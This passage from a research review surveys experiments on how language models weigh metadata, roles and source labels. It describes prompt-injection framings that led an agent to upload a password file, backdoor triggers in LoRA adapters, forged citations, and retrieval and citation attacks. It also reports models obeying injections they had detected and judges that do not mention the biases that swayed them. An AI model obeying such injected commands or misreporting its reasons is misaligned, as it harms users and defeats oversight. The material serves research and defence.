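Training with metadata can make a model worse at working out the same information for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated sentences through five levels of grammatical rules, choosing one of two rule sets at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. The metadata recorded some or all of these choices. Half of the training sentences included the metadata, and the other half had blank markers instead.

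They then gave the models the beginnings of sentences, without metadata, and measured how often the completed sentence was grammatical:

| Length of the beginning, in tokens | No metadata in training | Three levels labelled | All five levels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Measurements of their internal states suggested that they had not identified the grammar. With longer prompts, they did about as well as the ordinary models, and those trained with three labels did slightly better. This fits the first study by Fan and colleagues, in which addresses helped only when solved examples made the prompt longer.

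Higuchi and colleagues also found that models trained with metadata had a lower average loss than ordinary models only when the metadata was present during testing.

A search result with a title and one line of text resembles the short prompts in this experiment. If the title is false, a model has little other text to correct the impression, and training with labels may have made it worse at using that text. This is an inference, since the labels in the grammar experiment were always true.

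### Metadata that selects the answer

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether models can use metadata to choose the right answer to questions whose answers vary by place, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" They trained models on news articles headed by the web address, country and continent of the source, and trained matching models on the same articles without these fields. They then asked each of 1,700 questions with the metadata of two different countries, and counted how often a model's ranking of the answers shifted towards the locally correct one for both countries.

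| Size of model | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

All of these models received the metadata during the test. Without it, none could switch, because the two versions of a question were then identical. Training with metadata added less than three points at either size, so most of the switching did not depend on that training. The models could already use a country's name in the prompt, and the larger ones did so much more often.

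The address alone improved prediction of news text nearly as much as all three fields together. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that addresses identify the news outlet and often reveal a country through endings such as `.jp`. But models trained without any text from one continent predicted that continent's news worse, whatever metadata they received.

This sensitivity is useful for a user in Japan who wants a Japanese answer. But someone who writes a false country into the metadata may also change which fact the model states, without making any false claim about the fact itself.

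### Learning from sources marked as reliable

An experiment suggested that metadata can also affect how readily a model learns the claims in its training documents. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

In the first stage, random aliases replaced the names of famous people. A statement such as `qwerty xyz Cleopatra` began with one of two random tags, here `qwerty`, and asserted that the alias `xyz` stood for Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers about `xyz` showed whether the statement was true. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.

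In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about these people better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model could only have learned the difference from how accurate the statements with each tag had been in the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in larger models.

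However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. If so, a forger would not need to imitate a reliable source and could use any name without a bad record.

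A more recent experiment with a larger model found much less sensitivity to sources. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. If the claim was reasonably plausible, the model usually adopted it, used it in related tasks such as writing software for an oven, and defended it in debate. Making the documents look more or less credible barely changed the result.

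The two experiments differed in how much using the source helped a model's predictions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues contradicted every statement from one source, so a model that used the tags could predict the answers better. The documents that Slocum and colleagues generated all agreed with one another, so a model could predict them well by learning the claim regardless of where it appeared. A document's respectable appearance may therefore have little influence on what a model learns unless the training data has made it useful to distinguish between sources.

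### Planted markers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model rely on a marker unrelated to the task. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. A setting called the rank determines the adapter's capacity.

Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, used this method to train models to sort texts into categories. In some of the training data, they added a single date to the texts of one category, such as `2014-09-25` in front of a sentence from a company's financial statement. They then added dates to all 25,000 texts in a test set with two categories:

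| Category with dates in training | Texts assigned to the first category | Texts assigned to the second category |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| First | 24,686 | 314 |
| Second | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined the outcome in nearly every case, regardless of the rest of the text. Its position made little difference. Country names and formatting tags had similar effects.

An adapter with more capacity did not reliably solve the problem. When half the training examples contained one planted token, the loss of accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points at rank 1 to about 11 at rank 64. When planted tokens made up a tenth of each affected text, the loss instead shrank from about 2.5 points to 1.2. Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest that higher-capacity adapters learn a faint shortcut more thoroughly, but can also learn more of the real task when the planted signal is strong.

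Such a marker can enter a dataset by accident. If a company collects its complaints from a website that prints a date on every message and its compliments from one that doesn't, the date will separate the two perfectly. An attacker can also plant a marker. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users download adapters from public collections, often with little checking, and poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter a hidden trigger.

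The task in the experiment by Sekhsaria and colleagues was to choose from a fixed list of categories, so a single marker could influence the answer unusually directly. A marker might have less control over a model that writes free text.

### From research models to products

Most companies do not publish how they train the models in their products, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those models learned from text with metadata placed before it. One exception is *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun on an openly released model with 196 billion parameters. It describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. StepFun trained the model to predict both the metadata and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then only the text, because the developers assumed that the model had already learned to use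 the metadata. The method has therefore been used on a model more than twenty times the size of the largest one that Gao and colleagues tested.

A model trained without such a recipe may still respond to metadata, as the ordinary models did in the tests with Wikipedia's address and with country names. How strongly a commercial model responds is harder to predict from these experiments, because developers also train their models after pretraining to follow instructions and behave safely. Gao and colleagues did not study how this later training interacts with metadata.

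This later training could teach a model to distrust unverified addresses and titles. It would need examples in which the metadata is false and the model does better by ignoring it, which ordinary web crawls rarely provide. Without such training, general progress may not be enough. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at accounting for how reliable its source was.

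## Probing experiments: how models represent where text comes from

The training experiments show that models use labels, but they don't show how a model tracks who wrote each part of a text. To study this, researchers examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token as it processes the text. Most of this work concerns roles such as "user" and "tool", not publishers or web addresses.

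### The ranking of instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by the role they come from, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages. Models should use the output of tools, including any web page they fetch, as information for the answer but not follow instructions in it. Many models also have a role for their own reasoning, which they write before answering and normally act on.

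Models differ widely in how well they follow this ranking. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON (a data format) and a user message asking for plain prose. The models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model.

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misidentified which role the text came from, or it may have identified the role correctly and followed the instruction anyway. The output looks the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

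### Reading a role from activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. At each layer of the model, a token's activations form a long list of numbers, h. For each role r, the probe has a matching list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

score(r) = w(r) · h + b(r)

For each role, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Researchers fit the weights using tokens whose roles they know, without changing the model. If this simple classifier succeeds on new text, the activations contain information that distinguishes the roles.

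A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to recognise requests instead of user tags, because user messages tend to be questions or requests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by wrapping identical web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They used 250 passages per model, which gave about 1,250 tagged sequences, and added filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. They trained the probe on the passages' tokens but not on the tags themselves, so it could distinguish roles only by how each tag changed the model's representation of the text after it.

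The probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role the token's "Userness", and name the others similarly, such as "Toolness" for the tool role.

### When style and tag disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role. Without any tags, it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning again scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role, so its style was enough to produce the high reasoning score regardless of the tags.

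They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and tested four models, first with the correct tags and then with everything inside the tool tags that normally surround a fetched web page:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
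| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags determined how the model represented the text's source, Userness in tool tags would be close to 0% and Toolness close to 100%. The gap between the two scores was smaller for commands hidden in actual web pages, which averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness across 100 pages in gpt-oss-20b.

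For the system role, the text's position mattered more than its tag. Untagged text at the start of gpt-oss-20b's input scored close to 100% for that role, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" to describe how text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. They also found that text imitating a model's reasoning could make several models comply with requests they normally refused. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), an essay on the same research, reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist this.

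The essay adds that gpt-oss-20b is an unusually clear case. All the tested models separated user text from assistant text well, but a linear probe could pick out a reasoning role in fewer of them.

Tags and writing style both affect what kind of text a model expects next. These scores may reflect only that expectation, rather than a representation of who is speaking. The probe's probabilities also have to add up to 100% across the roles it was trained on, so it cannot classify untagged text as belonging to none of them.

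### Claiming to be the user

Users have no single writing style to imitate, so to study attacks on agents, Ye and colleagues varied a page's claims about the source of a command. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords to an outside server. They put the same command in 212 different frames. Some contained explicit statements that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others imitated the formatting of other chat models, and 30 contained no claim about a role.

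Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain statement such as "the following text is from the user" therefore shifted the activations in the same direction as a real user tag.

Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 trials with randomly chosen frames and pages. They grouped the trials by the Userness of the command, measured before the agent responded. The agent sent out the file in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Userness also predicted attack success among frames that claimed the same role. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a successful attack.

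The trials used text hidden in the page itself, so they do not measure the effect in titles, meta descriptions or query parameters, which can carry the same statement. The trials do show that a model may treat a sentence as the user's because the sentence claims to be, even when software has correctly labeled the whole page as tool output.

### Recognising an attack and obeying it anyway

Other probes suggest that models often do encode the presence of an injected command. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained such a command. The probes used the activations from just before the model began its response.

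AUROC measures a probe's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in their training data. The probe on Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 0.977, so the signal is not confined to small models.

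Some of these models still followed many of the attacks. Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in 634 cases where the probe had detected an injected command. In 47% of them, the reasoning explicitly stated the risk, but the model failed to act on it. In another 31%, the reasoning did not mention the risk.

This may only seem to contradict the idea that models obey because they mistake the command for the user's, since the two groups measured different things. Ye and colleagues scored the words of the command itself, while Dong and colleagues scored the model's state after it had read everything. A command could resemble user text and still stand out because it appears in a tool result. When Dong and colleagues compared 128 possible descriptions of what their probes detected, the best match for two of the Qwen models was that a tool output contained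 a directive about how to respond.

A probe can also score well by learning a shortcut. If injected commands make a tool result longer, for example, the probe can learn to detect length. Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on little data did much better in familiar settings than in new ones, and that the gap narrowed with more training data.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested adapted versions of both probes, along with other detectors, on two newer open models. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model, and scored attacks that succeeded separately from those that failed. The figures are AUROC:

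| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated failed ones, as expected if attacks succeed through role confusion. This is not a strict replication, because Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt, not a user message. They had also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that presented the command as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma 4, so the probe may partly have detected that wording. On Qwen3.6, they made up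 only 53 of 800, and the difference between successful and failed attacks was larger.

Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction, identified successful attacks better than the role probe did on both models. Role confusion may therefore be only part of the explanation. PIShield, which was trained to detect the presence of an injection, by contrast did best on attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant command is easy for a model to both recognise and reject.

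### Cause or correlation

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining probes with steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

In the agent trials, Ye and colleagues changed the text around the command but did not directly change the activations. They chose the frames at random, so the trials are good evidence that framing affects obedience. Userness predicted obedience but may not have caused it, because a frame could raise Userness and separately make the agent more likely to obey.

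Balp-Straffon and colleagues used steering to study conflicts between system prompts and user messages. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Before the model had written anything, a probe predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were presented reached 80%.

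They then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Adding the average of four probes' weights to its activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, but adding the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. So the model's choice depends at least partly on something researchers can find and change, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they have found it. The experiment covered only one model, and two of the eight versions of the conflicts did not respond to steering.

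Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether the tags affected behaviour by comparing these conflicts with ones in which both instructions were in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction when it came from the system prompt, the opposite of what developers intend. The newer Gemma 4 31B was 45 points more likely to follow it, and gpt-oss-20b was 20 points more likely. Tags can evidently influence the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ye and colleagues studied most closely, even though style dominates the probe's readings.

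A model may also represent a distinction and then partly lose it. The partial separation that Pant and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B peaked at layer 8 and then shrank steadily towards the output. If this happens in other models, a probe in the middle layers could find a distinction that has little influence on the answer.

### From roles to publishers

The role probes had no category for a publisher or a web address. Even a model that identified every role correctly could still mistake a phishing site for a legitimate one.

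Models may judge publishers as they seem to judge roles, by cues that are easy to copy, and a publisher's name often comes with no secure tag. But an experiment in *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) is a reason for caution about this inference. Zeng gave Llama 3.1 8B two kinds of conflicting instructions. In one, the system prompt conflicted with the user's message. In the other, both instructions were in the user's message, and each was attributed to a different source: a chief executive versus an intern, the journal *Nature* versus a personal blog, or a majority of professionals versus a minority.

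Probes could predict which instruction the model would follow in both kinds of conflict, but the activation patterns they used for one kind were almost unrelated to those they used for the other. The model may therefore process a role and a claimed authority differently, and findings about one may not apply to the other. This evidence is weak, however, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that different standard methods can produce nearly unrelated patterns even for the same distinction.

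Zeng also estimated how strongly each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its answer. When the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, the system prompt's instruction prevailed in 11% of cases. An instruction supposedly backed by most professionals prevailed in 72%, although the only evidence of their backing was a sentence in the prompt.

Researchers could more directly study how models represent publishers by adapting the method Ye and colleagues used for roles. They would place identical text under the addresses of different publishers, train a probe to tell the publishers apart, and apply the probe to pages falsely presented as coming from one of them. They could then use steering to test whether the model's representation of the publisher affects which claims it treats as true.

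## Experiments on source labels: whose claims models believe

To test whether a publisher's name changes a model's answers, researchers can show the model two conflicting claims, each with a source label stating where it came from, and then change the labels but not the claims. This doesn't require examining the model's activations. The labels contain no instructions, so they can affect the answer only as evidence.

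### Invented sources for invented facts

A model may have learned from its training how far to trust a real newspaper. To exclude such knowledge, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?*. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on a single point. In one pair, the tables gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987.

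There were four kinds of source: government bodies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers such as the "Arvenholm Examiner", social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private people with ordinary names. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to choose between the two answers. They measured how much the labels changed the probability of an answer:

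preference = P(answer A, with labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

In an example with made-up numbers, the registry's table comes first, and the model gives the registry's date a probability of 70% even without labels, because it tends to pick the first option. The labels raise this to 80%, an increase of 10 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the labels raise the probability of the registry's date from 30% to 44%, an increase of 14 points. The model's preference for the registry is the average of the two increases, 12 points. Subtracting the unlabelled result removes the effect of the model's habit of picking the first option, which was strong in many of the models.

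All 13 models favoured claims with a named source over claims marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by private people and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Rewording the instructions or changing the answer symbols did not change the combined ranking.

The models also favoured sources that claimed to be more popular. They preferred newspapers with a stated circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and social media accounts with more followers over those with fewer. When Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers instead, the preference disappeared, so large numbers alone did not explain it. Academic titles, gender and age had only weak effects.

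None of these sources exists, so the models could not have known or looked up their records. A name that sounded like a registry was enough to influence their answers. A forger can therefore invent an institution instead of impersonating a known one. Similarly, in the training experiments, the invented address `www.factcheckfun.com` slightly improved a model's answers.

The set-up made the labels conspicuous, because the instructions mentioned sources and any table without one was marked as such. When Schuster and colleagues removed both reminders, the preference for attributed claims weakened, but almost all the models still favoured claims from institutions. The models also had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first. In a version that let them reply that the question could not be answered, most seldom did, although nothing in the tables settled the question.

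### Repeating a claim

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether a weak source could win by repetition. They set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
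| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second copy of the text from the same user had almost as much effect as a copy from a second user, but adding a second user without another copy had little effect. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. A forger can exploit this, because putting the same page at several addresses is easier than recruiting several independent witnesses.

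Newer models may be less susceptible. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models stories in which sources disagreed, and varied whether agreeing reports came from one original observation or from two. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the choice by 2 points, and having another speaker pass on the same report changed it by about 6. When the second speaker's report rested on a separate observation, the choice changed by a further 59 points. A careful reader would treat the three cases in roughly the same way. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol also gave more weight to two speakers with separate observations than to two who shared one, by 75 and 42 points respectively. But the stories stated where each report came from, which copied web pages rarely do, so the difference from the earlier result could be due to the task as well as the models.

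Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to resist repetition. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to reproduce the teacher's answers to prompts without repetition, both when it saw the same prompt and when it saw a version with one table repeated. The quantity that training reduced was:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on repeated prompt)

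D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

The training prompts used only newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government bodies and social media users. When an unattributed claim competed with one from a government source, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repeating the unattributed claim from 45.9 points to 9.6, a 79.2% reduction. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so 72.5% of it remained. When a government source competed with a social media user, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%.

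These results come from a single small model, although they held across seven training runs. The method also does nothing about false source names. It is designed to preserve the model's original ranking of sources, so a forged government label would keep most of its advantage.

### Known brands in agents' choices

A source label that names a real brand also brings in whatever a model has learned about that brand. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini, by attaching the names of different publishers, journals and shops to near-identical content. The larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar.

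They then had models choose one of three real news articles about each of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models chose, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

The models generally treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike if they were spelled similarly. But GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that this reliance on spelling could help impersonators. Models might favor a lookalike name as they would the real brand, and might stop favoring a real outlet when it appears under an unfamiliar handle.

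*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers. It treated a result's registrable domain as its source and compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

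Sometimes one of two results met one requirement fewer. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and the agent chose only one of them, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. With the sites the other way round, it did so 2% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect qualities that the list of requirements did not cover, so Song and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they swapped the sources of two results and left their titles and descriptions unchanged. The figures show how much more often an agent chose the same item under the preferred site's label:

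| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 points | 20.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 points | 13.3 points | 13.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 points | 11.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 points | 14.9 points | 21.4 points |

In another test, Song and colleagues hid all source information and then restored it in stages. Restoring the web address alone brought back most of the effect, and restoring source names in the text added little. This is mildly reassuring, since the registrable domain is the hardest of these fields to forge. But the address already identified the source by the time the names were restored, so the test does not show how the agents would respond to a famous name in the title of a page at an unknown address.

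Models can learn a preference of this kind from ordinary training when a source label predicts quality, and they can keep applying it when the label is no longer informative. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names such as "Kelto" and "Varnis", rewarding them for choosing the better product. When one shop's name accompanied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name accompanied the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose it about a quarter of the time, and when the split was even, they showed no preference.

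### Dates and descriptions of authors

Dates should matter much more when a question is about something that changes than when it isn't. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models, the newest from 2024. They asked each model to rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query, then added invented publication dates and asked again. They dated the passage that had ranked first 1926 and made each later one a year newer, up to 2025 for the last. The average date of the top ten moved forward by up to 4.8 years, and by 1.3 to 1.4 years for GPT-4o.

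This design exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the top ten began with the oldest possible dates and any instability in the ranking would make them look newer. A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the passage a model had first preferred was given the date 1980 and the other was given 2025, the model changed its choice in up to 25% of cases on average.

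Dates also affect language models that compare other models' answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then reversed the labels. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, where a recent date is no sign of quality, the labels changed GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and those of a Gemini model by 4. The judges also preferred responses labelled as coming from an expert, then an ordinary person, then a language model, then an unknown source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely mentioned such labels in their written explanations, so someone who checks only the explanations would miss most of the influence.

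Some current models handle dates better when the text makes their relevance clear. Zhang and colleagues independently varied when an event happened and where its report appeared in the prompt. Timing changed GPT-6 Sol's choice by 99.8 points, while the report's position changed it by 0.2. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 52 and 44 points, so position mattered nearly as much as timing.

A description of a statement's author can change how models rate it in ways that no record of accuracy would justify. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when no author was given. Attributing the statements to Chinese authors lowered the ratings from all four models, with the largest drop in DeepSeek's.

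*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that leading models often declined to assess information because of how the prompt described the person who reported it. In the most extreme case, they declined 46% of the time when the reporter was described as Black and 9% when the reporter was described as white. When they did assess the information, they relied on the Black reporter slightly more than on the white one. The likely cause is training that teaches models not to use race in their answers. Some models seem to follow this by discarding the report along with the description of the reporter.

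### Citations and signs of rigour

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) was an early study of conflicting evidence. It gave models a contentious yes-or-no question with one paragraph on each side, in both orders, and counted how often the answer followed each paragraph. The models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a paragraph was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references. Their stated opinions of a paragraph also had little to do with whether it swayed their answers.

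Newer models respond to citations, though not always by believing the claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven.

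Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. A citation seems to have made the first three models doubt a claim whether or not it was true. This would help against a forger spreading a falsehood, but a forger could also exploit it to discredit a fact by attaching a dubious reference.

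A fabricated paper in an elite journal had no more effect than one in an obscure journal. Authors' surnames made no meaningful difference either, and the year of the citation changed error rates by no more than 2 points. Schuster and colleagues did find a preference for institutions, but their models had to choose between two equally plausible claims about fictional entities and had little besides the labels to go on. Khurana and colleagues presented claims about the real world one at a time, and a model could compare each claim with its own knowledge.

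Their error rates should be read with some caution. A small model, Qwen3-8B, graded the answers. It had the correct labels but could not check whether a cited work existed, though it agreed well with human graders on a sample of 1,500. The largest effects were on general-knowledge claims, for which the "real" citations were to unrelated papers.

Impossible statistics can still give a source authority. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company retains. One dissenting source described a sound method, but its study of 2,400 people reported a 95% confidence interval (the margin of uncertainty around an estimate) only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossibly narrow for a sample of that size.

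Pradhan and Goley scored how much a model relied on the dissenting source, from 0 (its estimate matched the other sources' average) to 1 (its estimate matched the dissenter's). Across their three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the dissenter's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Yet when asked to review the dissenter's claim alone, it identified the overly narrow interval every time. Models sometimes noticed the problem during the conversation task too, but usually still endorsed the source.

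### Forged attribution in retrieval systems

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. An attacker who can add to the collection can forge the information that accompanies a document. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) attacked systems that retrieve images with descriptive text, changing only the text. The attack often succeeded, even without knowledge of the system's internals. Checking whether the text resembled the image did not stop it, because the attack optimised the false text to fit both the image and the likely question.

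Attackers can also make a model name the wrong source in its answer. In the attacks described in *CiteShade* (2026), one document determines the answer while the model cites another. A reader who sees a respectable source cited may accept a claim that came from the attacker. The models that cited sources most readily were the easiest to attack this way, regardless of size or accuracy.

*CiteShade* also tests a defence that checks whether the cited document influenced the answer. On the study's main model, it caught 77% of attacks with a false positive rate of 6%. The defence was almost useless on models whose ordinary citations had little influence on their answers, and attackers who adapted to it could still gain overall.

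### When relying on a source is sensible

A preference for institutions can be reasonable. A civil registry is more likely than an anonymous account to have someone's correct date of birth, and if nothing else distinguishes two claims, even weak evidence is a good reason to choose one. In the earlier example, forgers had put a publisher's name on 60% of unreliable documents, but a document with the name was still more likely than not to be reliable. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but add that outside interests can capture institutions and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

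A better test of gullibility is whether a label's influence changes when the reasons for accepting it change. Drawing on psychology, *Under the Influence* (2026) calls the corresponding human ability "epistemic vigilance", the capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motives.

One reason to believe a source is its track record. Zhang and colleagues gave models two sources that supported opposite answers. One source had been correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. They asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which answer to choose. Then they swapped the two sources' records.

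With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information. A source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, so its answer is 87.5% likely to be correct if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A model that always picks the likelier answer should therefore switch answers every time the records are swapped, a change of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in answers after the swap |
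|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but some barely used this knowledge. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) had similarly found that a language model's stated confidence did not reflect how unreliable the evidence was. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a current model can do much better, at least when the prompt states each source's record and presents it as verified.

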